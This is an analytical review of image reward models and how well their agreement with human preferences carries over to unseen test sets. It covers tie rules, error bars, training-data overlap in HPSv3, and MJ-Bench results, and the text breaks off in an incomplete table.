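# How well image reward models predict human judgments they were not trained on

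## What the scorers are and how agreement with people is measured

An image reward model, or scorer, takes a text prompt and an image and returns a number meant to predict how much people will like the image as an answer to the prompt. Its developers train it on human comparisons, in which people look at images for one prompt and mark the one they prefer. A preference pair is two images for the same prompt with a label for the preferred one. A generator is a model that makes images from text prompts.

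Scorers exist because human comparison is the standard for image quality but costs too much to repeat for every experiment. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used their scorer in three ways that have since become common. They generated 64 images for a prompt and kept the one with the highest score. They used the score to train a generator to produce higher-scoring images. They also ranked generators by their average score over many images instead of using a panel of raters. Each use works only if the scorer agrees with people about prompts and images that were not in its training data.

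Instead of using a scorer, a researcher can show two images to a general multimodal language model (a chatbot that accepts pictures) and ask which is better. A model used this way is called a judge.

### The main scorers

Most of the scorers from 2023 and 2024 start from CLIP, a model that turns a text and an image into two vectors whose similarity measures how well the image matches the text. Fine-tuning on human choices makes that similarity depend less on this match and more on whether people prefer the image.

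HPS (Wu, Sun and colleagues, *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, 2023) is a CLIP model fine-tuned on 25,205 choices that Discord users made among two to four Stable Diffusion images. PickScore (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, *Pick-a-Pic*, 2023) was built from a larger CLIP and 583,747 comparisons by users of the researchers' own web app. HPSv2 (Wu, Hao and colleagues, *Human Preference Score v2*, 2023) uses a CLIP of the same size as PickScore's and 798,090 choices by hired annotators. MPS (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, 2024) adds a module to CLIP that directs the model to one aspect of the image at a time. Its dataset has 918,315 pairs, each labeled for aesthetics, detail, match to the prompt and overall quality.

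ImageReward instead builds on BLIP, another image-and-text model. It combines the image and text features, and a small network then turns them into a score. Its dataset has 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts.

By 2025 developers had moved to vision-language models, which are language models with an image encoder attached. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, put a small scoring network on top of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL and collected 1.17 million comparisons. Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, trained UnifiedReward from LLaVA-OneVision 7B on about 236,000 samples. Only some 36,000 of those are comparisons of generated images; the rest are ratings of single images, video, and answers to questions about pictures. UnifiedReward is somewhere between a scorer and a judge, because it writes its output as text, either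 a rating of one image or a statement that one image is better than another.

The 2023 scorers are outdated as designs, but researchers still use them daily to evaluate image generators. *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains fast generators to imitate slow ones and compares methods by PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2, along with two measures of image quality and a win rate. Its headline result is a rise in HPSv2 from 28.23 to 30.93 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The generated images in HPSv2's training set came from CogView2, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, so the result depends on HPSv2 still predicting human preferences for images from a much later generator.

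### From comparisons to scores

People supply choices, and a scorer has to supply numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that image A beats image B depends only on the difference between their scores a and b:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Equal scores give 50%, and the probability climbs towards 100% as a pulls ahead. Training then minimises, over all the pairs, the loss

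loss = −log P(preferred image beats the other)

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4 (invented numbers), the difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that A wins is 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or about 69%. If the annotator preferred A, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37, and the training step pushes the two scores further apart. If the annotator preferred B, the loss is −log 0.31 = 1.17, and the step pushes the scores towards each other. The second push is more than twice as strong because its size is proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.69 when the annotator preferred B and 0.31 when the annotator preferred A.

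ImageReward uses this loss unchanged. The formulas for PickScore, HPSv2 and MPS look different, but they give the same probability for two images. PickScore and MPS are also trained on ties, with a target of one half for each image. In the example, a tie would pull the scores of 1.2 and 0.4 together. Ma and colleagues modify the loss in HPSv3 by giving each image a mean and a spread instead of a single score, and averaging the probability over both spreads. This reduces the effect of labels that annotators were unsure about. Wang and colleagues train UnifiedReward without Bradley–Terry, as an ordinary language model that learns to produce the words of the correct answer.

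The loss depends only on score differences between images for the same prompt, so a score of 1.2 need not mean the same thing for two prompts, let alone for two scorers. Averages over a shared list of prompts are still comparable between generators, because any offset specific to a prompt cancels. Since each image gets a single score, if A outscores B and B outscores C, then A outscores C. A judge that compares two images at a time could prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A.

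### Pairwise accuracy and ties

The most common measure of agreement is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the scorer gives the higher score to the image people preferred. Random guessing gets 50%. It gets less when the task is to pick one image from a larger set. Wu and colleagues put it at 26.1% on the HPS test set, where most prompts come with four images, so accuracy on that test is not directly comparable with pairwise accuracy.

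Because people disagree, even the best possible scorer falls short of 100% accuracy. If three in four people prefer image A to image B, no scorer can do better than 75% against the label of one person drawn at random, and two people drawn at random agree only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). A scorer that learns the majority preference can therefore beat the rate at which individuals agree with each other. In their HPSv2 paper, Wu and colleagues give that rate as 65.3% for ImageReward's test set and 78.1% for their own, so an accuracy of 65% is respectable on the first but poor on the second.

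Ties complicate all this. Many annotation schemes let people answer that neither image is better, and a scorer with continuous output almost never returns two equal numbers. Imagine 100 pairs of which 20 are ties, and a scorer that never predicts a tie and gets 56 of the other 80 right:

| Treatment of ties | The scorer | A coin flip | Answering "tie" every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 70% (56 of 80) | 50% | not defined |
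| Kept as a third possible answer | 56% | 40% | 20% |
| Half a point when only the label or only the prediction is a tie | 66% | 50% | 60% |

The same scorer gets three accuracies 14 points apart, and the random baseline changes too. Kirstain and colleagues use the half-point rule and let each model declare a tie when its two predicted probabilities are within a threshold tuned for that model. Their random baseline is 56.8%, not 50%. A predictor that always answered "tie" would score 56.8% if 68 of their 500 test labels were ties, which may well be where the number comes from.

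Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) argue in *Ties Matter* for keeping ties as a third answer when evaluating machine translation metrics, where the same problem arises. They say a metric should get credit for recognising two equally good outputs, and that throwing out tied pairs discards information. Because their rule puts metrics that never tie at a disadvantage, they pair it with tie calibration, which introduces ties into a metric's scores before the comparison.

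Counting or dropping ties can reverse a ranking, so an accuracy is nearly impossible to interpret without its tie rule. Wang and colleagues report accuracy both ways on GenAI-Bench (votes), a test set made from users' votes between two generators' images (an unrelated benchmark built from human ratings has the same name). PickScore leads HPSv2 by 53.2% to 51.6% when ties are counted, but HPSv2 leads by 68.4% to 67.2% when they are dropped.

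### Agreement about generators

Often the goal is to find which generator is better overall. Researchers then rank the generators once by human judgments and once by the scorer's average scores. Rank correlation measures how similar the two rankings are, from 1 if they are identical to −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Xu and colleagues provide an example small enough to do by hand. Human raters put six generators in the order Openjourney, Stable Diffusion 2.1, DALL·E 2, Stable Diffusion 1.4, Versatile Diffusion, CogView 2. Plain CLIP, with no preference training, gave the same six the ranks 2, 4, 3, 1, 5 and 6. Spearman's correlation uses the squared differences in rank, here 1, 4, 0, 9, 0 and 0, which add up to 14:

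ρ = 1 − 6 × 14 / (6 × (6² − 1)) = 0.60

Kendall's correlation instead counts pairs of generators. Six generators make 15 pairs, and the two orderings agree on 11 and disagree on 4, so τ = (11 − 4) / 15 = 0.47. Spearman's correlation for the same data is 0.60, so a Spearman figure from one paper is not comparable to a Kendall figure from another. With only six generators, 0.60 is not much evidence of agreement, because a random ordering does at least that well about one time in eight.

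A scorer can have high rank correlation even when its pairwise accuracy is low. One that is right on only 60% of pairs may still order generators perfectly, because averaging over hundreds of prompts cancels out errors that do not favour any one generator. A scorer could also order generators perfectly if it only identified which generator made each image and scored the image by how much people like that generator. It would do well on pairs of images from different generators but no better than chance on pairs from the same generator. Pairwise accuracy therefore depends partly on how many same-generator pairs a dataset contains. Zhang and colleagues built the dataset behind MPS so that both images come from the same generator in 20% of pairs, while HPSv2's dataset has no such pairs.

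### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of pairs, so a different sample would have given a slightly different accuracy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the standard way to estimate this uncertainty. For an accuracy p on n independent pairs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p. With 1,000 pairs and 60% accuracy, the standard error is 1.55 points, so the interval is about plus or minus 3 points. With the 500 examples in PickScore's own test set and an accuracy near 70%, it is about plus or minus 4 points. Kirstain and colleagues report ±0.142 for PickScore's accuracy, but that figure measures variation between three training runs and doesn't include the sampling error of the test set.

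The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, and they seldom are. HPSv2's test set contains 153,000 human comparisons, but they come from only 400 prompts, with nine or ten images each and ten annotators. If all the comparisons were independent, an accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of 0.2 points. If each prompt counted as only one observation, the margin would be 3.9 points. The correct margin is somewhere between the two. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which use the data to estimate how correlated the items in a group are. On a language benchmark with many questions per text, they were three times as large as standard errors that assume independence.

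Comparing two scorers on the same pairs is easier than these intervals suggest, since both face the same hard cases. Only the pairs on which they differ affect the gap in accuracy. Suppose one scorer gets 62% and another 60% on the same 1,000 pairs. If they differ on 60 pairs and the first is right on 40 of them, the 2-point gap has an interval of 1.5 points either way and is probably real. If they differ on 200 and the first is right on 110, the interval is 2.8 points either way and the gap could be noise. Readers rarely have the pair-by-pair answers needed for this calculation. The main accuracy tables in the HPSv2, MPS and HPSv3 papers include no intervals.

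### What can change between training and test

The held-out part of the dataset that a scorer's developers trained it on is its home test set. Any other test set is an outside one. Four things can differ between the training data and a test set:

- The prompts. PickScore's come from people typing what they wanted to see. Those for HPSv2 are photo captions and user prompts that ChatGPT had stripped of style words.
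- The generators. These set how hard the pairs are as well as how they look: HPSv2's annotators agreed on 93% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the much weaker GLIDE, but on only 62% between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CogView2.
- The annotators, who may be users judging images they asked for or hired raters judging a stranger's request.
- The rule for keeping labels, for example whether one person's choice is enough or a pair stays in only when nearly everyone agrees.

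Even a home test set can differ from the training data in some of these four things. HPSv2's test set adds five generators that were absent from training, and it has ten annotators per prompt where the training set had one. An outside test set can also share sources with the training data. ImageReward, HPSv2 and MPS all draw prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of Stable Diffusion prompts, and Ma and colleagues built HPSv3's dataset by extending HPSv2's. In most comparisons between a home and an outside test set, all four things change at once, so readers cannot tell which of them caused a fall in accuracy.

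## Scorers tested on one another's test sets

The easiest way to test a scorer on outside data is to run it on the held-out part of another group's dataset, because the images and labels already exist. Ma and colleagues' August 2025 paper introducing HPSv3 has the widest such comparison of any paper that introduced one of the main scorers, covering eight models and four test sets.

Six of the eight models are scorers and two are baselines. One baseline is CLIP without any preference training. The other, the aesthetic predictor, is a small model trained on people's ratings of single pictures. It takes CLIP's image features as input, but not the prompt.

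HPDv2 and HPDv3 are the datasets behind HPSv2 and HPSv3. The four test sets look like this:

| Test set | Prompts | Images | Pairs and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 466 user prompts from DiffusionDB | Stable Diffusion only | 6,399 pairs, hired annotators |
| Pick-a-Pic | 500 prompts by 500 users of a web app | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, variants of Stable Diffusion XL | 500 pairs, each judged by the user who wrote the prompt |
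| HPDv2 | 300 DiffusionDB prompts rewritten by ChatGPT, 100 photo captions | Nine generators, plus real photographs for the captions | 15,300 pairs, ten hired annotators for each |
| HPDv3 | Photo captions, HPDv2 prompts and user prompts | 15 generators, from GLIDE to FLUX.1 dev, plus real photographs | Pairs on which 9 to 19 annotators largely agreed |

And these are the accuracies, in percent:

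| Model | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | **66.8** | **72.8** | **85.4** | **76.9** |
| MPS | 67.5 | 63.1 | 83.5 | 64.3 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 63.8 | **83.3** | 65.3 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | **70.5** | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| ImageReward | **65.1** | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| HPS | 61.2 | 66.7 | 77.6 | 63.8 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 57.4 | 56.8 | 76.8 | 59.9 |
| CLIP | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |

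Bold marks a home test set. HPSv3 has four because its training data includes pairs from all four datasets. HPS and MPS have none because the table leaves out their own datasets' test sets.

### Rows, columns and the order of the scorers

PickScore gets 70.5% on its own test set, 61.6% on ImageReward's and 79.8% on HPDv2. All eight models do best on HPDv2, so the differences between one model's scores mostly reflect how hard the test sets are.

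HPDv2 is easy because none of its pairs come from a single generator and some of its generators are far weaker than the rest. Wu and colleagues found that HPSv2 was 98.8% accurate on pairs from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, but 72.0% on pairs from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Stable Diffusion 1.4. The images in ImageReward's test set all come from Stable Diffusion, so a scorer can't gain much there by recognizing the weaker generator, and no model in the table scores above 67.5%.

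Models in the same column are scored on the same pairs, so comparing them is fairer. ImageReward gets 65.1% on its own test set, below both HPSv2 (65.7%) and MPS (67.5%). HPSv2's 0.6-point lead is within the margin of error, which for an accuracy of 65% would be 1.2 points if all 6,399 pairs were independent and 4.3 points if each prompt counted only once. MPS's 2.4-point lead falls between those two margins, so it may be real. Training on the dataset did not put ImageReward clearly ahead of two scorers that were not trained on its labels, though both were trained on other prompts from DiffusionDB.

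The aesthetic predictor gets 76.8% on HPDv2 even though it doesn't use the prompt. ImageReward uses the prompt and gets 74.0%. HPSv2 also uses the prompt and was trained on HPDv2, but it scores only 6.5 points higher than the aesthetic predictor. So most of the accuracy that any scorer reaches on HPDv2 can be reached without the prompt.

The instructions to annotators partly explain this. Wu and colleagues told them to rank the more attractive, undistorted image first even if the other matched the prompt better, and to use the match to the prompt to decide between images that were about equally appealing. The instructions for ImageReward's dataset also put fidelity above the match to the prompt in most cases, yet the aesthetic predictor scores only 57.4% there. The wide quality gaps between HPDv2's generators probably explain more of it.

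ImageReward's weakness seems to come from the model or the way it was fitted, rather than from its labels. When Ma and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model behind HPSv3 on ImageReward's data alone, it scored 80.5% on HPDv2, well above the aesthetic predictor.

The order of the scorers changes with the test set. The five scorers from 2023 and 2024 form ten pairs, and only three of these have the same winner on ImageReward's set and Pick-a-Pic. From best to worst, the order on ImageReward's set is MPS, HPSv2, ImageReward, PickScore, HPS, while on Pick-a-Pic it is PickScore, HPS, HPSv2, MPS, ImageReward. Eight pairs have the same winner on ImageReward's set and HPDv2. Five do on Pick-a-Pic and HPDv2, which is no better than chance.

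Some of these reversals involve differences of only a few tenths of a point. On HPDv2, for example, MPS scores 83.5% and HPSv2 83.3%. All five scorers beat plain CLIP on all four test sets, and ImageReward is the weakest of the five on every set except its own. Which of PickScore, HPSv2 and MPS is best depends on the test set.

### How large the home advantage is

A row mixes the home advantage with the difficulty of the test sets, and a column mixes it with the quality of the scorers. There is a simple way to cancel both. Three of the older scorers have their home test set in the table: ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2. In the three-by-three block of these scorers and their test sets, each scorer and each test set appears once in a home cell and twice in an outside cell. If scorer quality, test difficulty and home advantage simply add up, the first two drop out of the difference between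 the averages:

home average = (65.1 + 70.5 + 83.3) / 3 = 73.0

outside average = (61.1 + 74.0 + 61.6 + 79.8 + 65.7 + 63.8) / 6 = 67.7

That gives an average home advantage of 5.3 points. The three scorers also differ in architecture and training recipe, however, and a recipe may happen to suit one dataset. A better experiment holds the model fixed and changes only the training data. The supplement to the HPSv3 paper contains one, in which Ma and colleagues trained the same architecture on one older dataset at a time:

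| Training data | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | **65.5** | 64.4 | 80.5 | 63.4 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 61.0 | **70.6** | 80.2 | 64.9 |
| HPDv2 | 62.6 | 64.4 | **82.3** | 66.6 |
| Full HPSv3 mix | **66.8** | **72.8** | **85.4** | **76.9** |

The same calculation on the first three rows and columns, where only the data differs, still gives a home advantage of 4.0 points.

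The average hides large differences between datasets. The version trained on the same dataset beats the average of the other two by 6.2 points on Pick-a-Pic, 3.7 on ImageReward's set and 2.0 on HPDv2. For the published scorers, the margins are 8.1, 1.5 and 6.4. ImageReward therefore does have a home advantage, but its general weakness masks it. Most of HPSv2's apparent home advantage comes from being compared with ImageReward, a weak scorer.

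The HPSv3 table omits MHP, the dataset used to train MPS, but Zhang and colleagues ran another controlled comparison on it. When they trained PickScore's architecture on MHP, it got 70.7% of MHP's 10,000 test pairs right. PickScore itself, with the same architecture but no MHP data, got 69.5%, so training on MHP added about one point. Adding the module that lets image and prompt features interact raised accuracy from 70.7% to 74.1%, so MPS's 74.2% owes much more to its design than to its training data. That gain doesn't clearly carry over to other datasets, since MPS is less accurate than both PickScore and HPSv2 on HPDv3.

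The home advantage is one point on MHP and six on Pick-a-Pic, which suggests that it reflects how unusual a dataset is as much as how narrow a scorer is. Home test sets can also share annotators with the training data, as well as prompts and generators. Kirstain and colleagues made sure that no prompt was in both the training and test sets of Pick-a-Pic, but they did not separate the users, so PickScore may have been trained on other choices by the same 500 people whose judgments it was tested on.

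### Copied figures and different runs

The HPSv3 table combines results from several experiments. Of its 32 accuracies, 18 match figures in earlier papers to the decimal. Most of the figures in the ImageReward and HPDv2 columns match the table in the HPSv2 paper, the two MPS figures in those columns match the MPS paper, and five of the eight Pick-a-Pic figures match the Pick-a-Pic paper. Only the HPDv3 column is entirely new.

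The table's figure for PickScore on ImageReward's test set, 61.6%, is lower than the figure in three other papers. Wu and colleagues give 62.9%, Zhang and colleagues repeat that number, and Xu and colleagues, who built the test set, measured 62.78%. Ma and colleagues may have rerun PickScore under slightly different conditions, or the 61.6% may be an error. Using 62.9% instead lowers the home advantage calculated above only slightly, from 5.3 to 5.1 points.

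The differences between papers are larger. On HPDv2, the MPS paper reports 70.6% for ImageReward, while the HPSv2 and HPSv3 papers report 74.0%. The MPS paper's figures are also lower for HPS (73.1% against 77.6%) and the aesthetic predictor (72.6% against 76.8%), but higher for CLIP (71.2% against 65.1%). CLIP comes in several sizes, which could explain its difference. But ImageReward and HPS are single published models, and the test set has the same name, so something about the evaluation must have differed. The aesthetic predictor beats ImageReward in both sets of results, by 2.0 points in the MPS paper and 2.8 in the other two. In the MPS paper, plain CLIP also beats ImageReward.

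The MPS paper also reports the same overall accuracy on MHP, 65.51%, for HPS and HPSv2, and their accuracies on the three separate aspects differ by at most 0.01 points. Two models with different training data are unlikely to match this closely on all four measures. Most likely one model was run twice or one row was copied from the other, and readers can't tell which scorer the numbers belong to.

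These mismatches range from about one to six points, and a scorer's advantage on its own test set is about four or five. A lead of one or two points in a table assembled from several papers is therefore weak evidence that one scorer is better, even before accounting for sampling error.

Another problem with HPSv2's figure of 83.3% is that Wu and colleagues chose the model's training settings by searching for the highest accuracy on the HPDv2 test set, which normally inflates the result. The effect seems small here, because most of the neighbouring settings they reported scored between 82.7% and 83.3%. PickScore's developers did no such search and chose their final checkpoint using a separate validation set.

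### Ties in the Pick-a-Pic column

The Pick-a-Pic figures are harder to interpret because they may follow two different tie rules. Kirstain and colleagues used the half-point rule and tuned each model's tie threshold on the validation set. With this method, chance is 56.8%, and expert annotators from the researchers' own circle scored 68.0%.

Ma and colleagues' figures for CLIP, the aesthetic predictor, ImageReward, PickScore and HPS are identical to those in the Pick-a-Pic paper, so they follow its rule for ties. HPSv2, MPS and HPSv3 did not exist when that paper appeared, so their figures come from new runs. Ma and colleagues mention no tie rule or threshold where they present these accuracies. The simplest procedure would be to drop the ties, so that random guessing would score 50%.

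If 68 of the 500 labels are ties, which is the number the 56.8% chance level points to, the effect is easy to estimate. A scorer that never predicts a tie gets half a point on 13.6% of pairs and its ordinary accuracy on the other 86.4%. Suppose HPSv3's 72.8% is its accuracy with ties dropped. Under the older rule it would be

0.136 × 50% + 0.864 × 72.8% = 69.7%

which is slightly below PickScore's 70.5%. A well-chosen threshold might win back some of the difference. HPSv2 would go from 63.8% to 61.9% and MPS from 63.1% to 61.3%, about level with ImageReward. So it's unclear whether HPSv3 beats PickScore on PickScore's own test set at all.

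The lead would be doubtful even under a single rule. A gap of 2.3 points on 500 pairs is 11 or 12 pairs, which would exceed sampling error only if the two scorers disagreed on fewer than about 35 pairs. Two models with different architectures and training data very likely disagree on more than that.

The aesthetic predictor's 56.8% is suspicious in another way, because it exactly matches both the chance level and the score a model gets by calling every pair a tie. A model whose scores are of little use on the validation set will do best with a threshold so high that it always predicts a tie. If that happened here, the figure doesn't show which images the aesthetic predictor scores higher, and its last place in the column is an artefact of the tie rule.

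### HPSv3's training data

HPSv3 leads on three of the four test sets and comes second on ImageReward's. The HPSv3 paper presents this as robustness across datasets. Its main text describes HPSv3 as a model trained on HPDv3, which holds 1.17 million comparisons, but also mentions 1.5 million training pairs. A table in the supplement accounts for the difference:

| Source | Training pairs |
|---|---|
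| New HPDv3 comparisons | 652,000 |
| HPDv2, filtered | 250,000 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 350,000 |
| ImageReward | 120,000 |
| Midjourney users' choices | 150,000 |
| Total | 1,522,000 |

All four columns therefore test HPSv3 on datasets that also supplied some of its training pairs. The 120,000 ImageReward pairs are about 92% of that dataset's pairs outside the test set. No other scorer in the table was trained on pairs from more than one of the four datasets.

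HPSv3 was trained on pairs from both HPDv2 and HPDv3, while PickScore was trained on pairs from neither. This may explain some of the difference that Ma and colleagues take as a sign of HPSv3's stability: its accuracy falls only 8.5 points from HPDv2 to HPDv3, while PickScore's falls 14.2. On ImageReward's test set, MPS is more accurate than HPSv3, 67.5% to 66.8%, although it was trained on none of the 120,000 pairs used to train HPSv3.

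The versions of HPSv3 trained on a single dataset give some idea of how it would do on test sets from datasets it was not trained on. Among versions not trained on the test set's own dataset, the best results are 62.6% on ImageReward's set, 64.4% on Pick-a-Pic, 80.5% on HPDv2 and 66.6% on HPDv3. Older scorers that also lacked the matching training data do better on the first three. MPS gets 67.5% on ImageReward's set and 83.5% on HPDv2, and HPS gets 66.7% on Pick-a-Pic, if the tie rules are comparable. The newer architecture leads only on HPDv3, where it beats PickScore by one point.

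That comparison is somewhat unfair to HPSv3, because each of these versions was trained on a single dataset, and a mixture of the other three might generalise better than any one of them. Training on three of the datasets and testing on the fourth would settle this, but the paper doesn't include that experiment.

It is also unclear how much the larger model, with 7 billion parameters, contributes. When trained on the same data as an older model, it does about as well on that model's own test set: 65.5% against ImageReward's 65.1%, 70.6% against PickScore's 70.5%, and 82.3% against HPSv2's 83.3%. However, an experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests that the larger model contributes a lot. When both are trained on the full mix of data, it gets 76.9% on HPDv3, while a CLIP model gets 63.5%.

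However, that CLIP model looks badly trained. Its training data included 350,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, yet it gets 63.9% on that dataset, while PickScore, a CLIP of the same size, gets 70.5%. It also scores lower on HPDv3 than PickScore and HPSv2, neither of which was trained on the new HPDv3 comparisons. The training settings that suited the larger model may not have suited CLIP. Or a small model may be able to learn one dataset well but not four at once, in which case the larger model's advantage is that it can learn from a mix of datasets.

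Training on the full mix gives the clearest gain on HPDv3's test set, where the resulting model beats the version trained on HPDv2 by 10.3 points. On each of the three older test sets, it beats the version trained on the matching dataset by only 1.3 to 3.1 points. The amount of data grew in every case, so most of the 10.3 points are probably due to training on HPDv3's own pairs, which come from newer generators and have stricter labels.

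Readers easily miss the overlap because it appears only in the supplement. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a benchmark paper that uses HPSv3 for comparison, describes it as a model fine-tuned on HPDv3 and mentions no other data. *HPSv3++* (2026) also reports a result on HPDv3 for HPSv3's successor, 86.7%, up 9.8 points. The new model starts from a version of HPSv3 and keeps using HPDv3 pairs during further training, so this large improvement is on the same dataset as some of its training pairs.

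### Why PickScore leads on Pick-a-Pic

On the Pick-a-Pic test set, PickScore beats ImageReward by 9.4 points and HPS by 3.8. Kirstain and colleagues list as possible reasons differences in implementation (such as model size and type), the larger amount of training data, and differences in what the data contains. They left separating these to later work, and results published since then allow a partial answer.

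Differences in model and training recipe can explain only part of PickScore's 9.4-point lead over ImageReward. When Ma and colleagues used the same architecture throughout, training on Pick-a-Pic still gave 6.2 points more on this test set than training on ImageReward's data, which leaves about three points for the model and recipe. PickScore's use of CLIP is not an obvious advantage either. On ImageReward's data, Xu and colleagues got 63.0% with CLIP and 65.1% with BLIP, though they may have used a smaller CLIP than PickScore's.

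Dataset size is an even weaker explanation for the gap. Kirstain and colleagues say that their dataset, Pick-a-Pic, is more than five times the size of those behind HPS and ImageReward, but by their own counts it is 4.3 times the size of ImageReward's (583,747 comparisons against 136,892). HPDv2 is larger than Pick-a-Pic, with 645,090 training comparisons, yet the model trained on it gets 64.4% on Pick-a-Pic, the same as the model trained on ImageReward's much smaller dataset. HPS learned from only 25,205 choices and still gets 66.7%. More data helps, but not by enough to produce this gap. Within a single dataset, Xu and colleagues found that eight times as many prompts raised accuracy from 63.1% to 65.1%.

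The remaining possible explanation is the content of the data. Kirstain and colleagues stress that their labels come from users with a real interest in the images, while ImageReward's come from hired workers following written criteria. HPS also learned from users' choices, and it beats ImageReward by 5.6 points on Pick-a-Pic. But it also leads by 3.6 points on HPDv2 and 5.2 on HPDv3, where hired annotators supplied most or all of the labels. If learning from users were the main reason for HPS's lead, the lead should shrink much more on those two sets.

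The generators and their settings are at least as plausible a cause of PickScore's lead. Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of Stable Diffusion XL produced many of the images in Pick-a-Pic, and only PickScore, of the three scorers, was trained on images from them. The web app also varied the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the generator, and users usually preferred images made at a scale of 9 to those made at 3. PickScore could have learned from its hundreds of thousands of training pairs to recognise the look of a high guidance scale, which would help it on the test set. A test with the same users and kinds of prompts but different generators would show how much of the lead depends on the generators.

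## Suites that test scorers by type of fault: MJ-Bench, GenAI-Bench and Omni-RewardBench

A preference label records which image the user preferred, but not why. If a scorer gets a pair from Pick-a-Pic wrong, it may have missed an extra arm or ignored half the prompt, or the user may have had unusual taste. Starting in 2024, several groups built meta-evaluation suites, which are benchmarks that test scorers and judges instead of generators, to find out what kinds of errors they make.

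Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) object in *MJ-Bench* that existing image preference datasets rarely sort their pairs into categories. They looked for pairs in which one image is verifiably better, so a good scorer should get every pair right, which is not expected on the older test sets.

### How MJ-Bench makes its pairs

| Part | Source of the images | Fault in the worse image | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
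| Alignment | Pick-a-Pic, HPDv2 and ImageReward's dataset | Wrong object, attribute, action, count or position | 724 |
| Safety | Stable Diffusion XL, and nude images from the web | Violent, shocking, disgusting or sexual content | About 570 |
| Quality | Stable Diffusion XL, Pick-a-Pic and real photographs | Blur, or a distorted face, limb or object | 1,121 |
| Bias | Edited pictures of people for 80 occupations and 60 fields of study | None: the scores should be equal | No preference pairs |

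For the alignment part, a vision-language model checked both images in existing preference pairs for the five faults and kept a pair if only the rejected image had the fault. People then reviewed the remaining pairs. For violent and disturbing content, GPT-4 removed the one or two most harmful words from a prompt, and Stable Diffusion XL generated an image from each version. For sexual content, an inpainting model painted clothes over nudity. The quality pairs come from blurring an image (700 pairs) or repainting part of it badly (421 pairs).

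In most safety and quality pairs, one image is an edited copy of the other. This isolates the fault well, but images from two different generators seldom differ in this way. The alignment pairs are more natural, but they are not outside data for PickScore, HPSv2 or ImageReward, because each was trained on one of the datasets the pairs came from.

A scorer rates each image in a pair separately, and a score gap below a threshold counts as a tie. Chen and colleagues report accuracy both with ties dropped and with ties counted as wrong.

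### Results on MJ-Bench

Each cell gives accuracy in percent, first with ties dropped and then with ties counted as wrong. HPSv2.1 is an updated version of HPSv2. The row for open judges is a plain average over the 11 models with downloadable weights.

| Model | Alignment | Safety | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 64.6 / 58.8 | 42.2 / 37.2 | 89.6 / 83.8 |
| HPSv2.1 | 70.1 / 47.3 | 41.3 / 18.8 | 93.5 / 67.3 |
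| ImageReward | 64.7 / 50.9 | 38.7 / 24.9 | 81.8 / 63.5 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 52.7 / 32.4 | 53.6 / 27.0 | 92.5 / 69.6 |
| Open judges, average | 54.3 / 28.5 | 50.3 / 18.9 | 59.5 / 31.7 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5 / 61.5 | 100.0 / 35.3 | 98.7 / 97.6 |

The aesthetic predictor shows why sorting by fault is useful. It doesn't take the prompt as input, and it scores close to chance on alignment but 92.5% on quality. Its accuracy on HPDv2 is a single figure that combines the two abilities.

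Chen and colleagues conclude that small scorers do better than open judges on alignment and quality, while judges do better on safety and bias. The first conclusion holds whether ties are dropped or counted as wrong, but the second is less well supported. With ties dropped, the open judges average 50.3% on safety, which is chance level, and they lead only because the three preference-trained scorers fall below chance. With ties counted as wrong, the three scorers lead by 27.0% to 18.9%. GPT-4o's perfect score with ties dropped covers only about a third of the pairs, because it declared no preference on the rest.

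Scores below 50% suggest that the scorers systematically pick the unsafe image. In 177 of the safety pairs, the caption is a disguised request for the unsafe image, written to make models prefer it. A scorer trained to reward a match with the prompt will often choose that image.

The bias part uses no human preferences. A model passes on a pair of images showing people of different age, race or gender if it gives them nearly the same score for how likely they are to hold a given job. The open judges average 56.4% on this measure, and PickScore, HPSv2.1 and ImageReward average 42.3%. But a model that gave every image the same score would get 100%. LLaVA-1.5-7B has the highest result, 83.7%. With ties dropped, it is within two points of chance on both alignment and quality, so some of its apparent fairness may come from failing to tell images apart.

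The tie rule also reverses the order of the scorers on alignment. HPSv2.1 is first of the three when ties are dropped and last when they are counted as wrong. The two accuracies imply that the score gap exceeded the threshold on roughly 91% of pairs for PickScore, 79% for ImageReward and 67% for HPSv2.1. Dropping ties therefore tests each scorer on a different set of pairs, and this selection favours HPSv2.1 the most.

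### Words, numbers and image order

Another finding in the abstract of *MJ-Bench* is that judges give more accurate and stable feedback in words than in numbers. Chen and colleagues had 15 judges rate the alignment pairs on several scales, including a five-step verbal one from "Extremely Poor" to "Outstanding". With ties counted as wrong, the averages were:

| Scale | 11 open judges | 4 closed judges |
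|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 22.7% | 58.8% |
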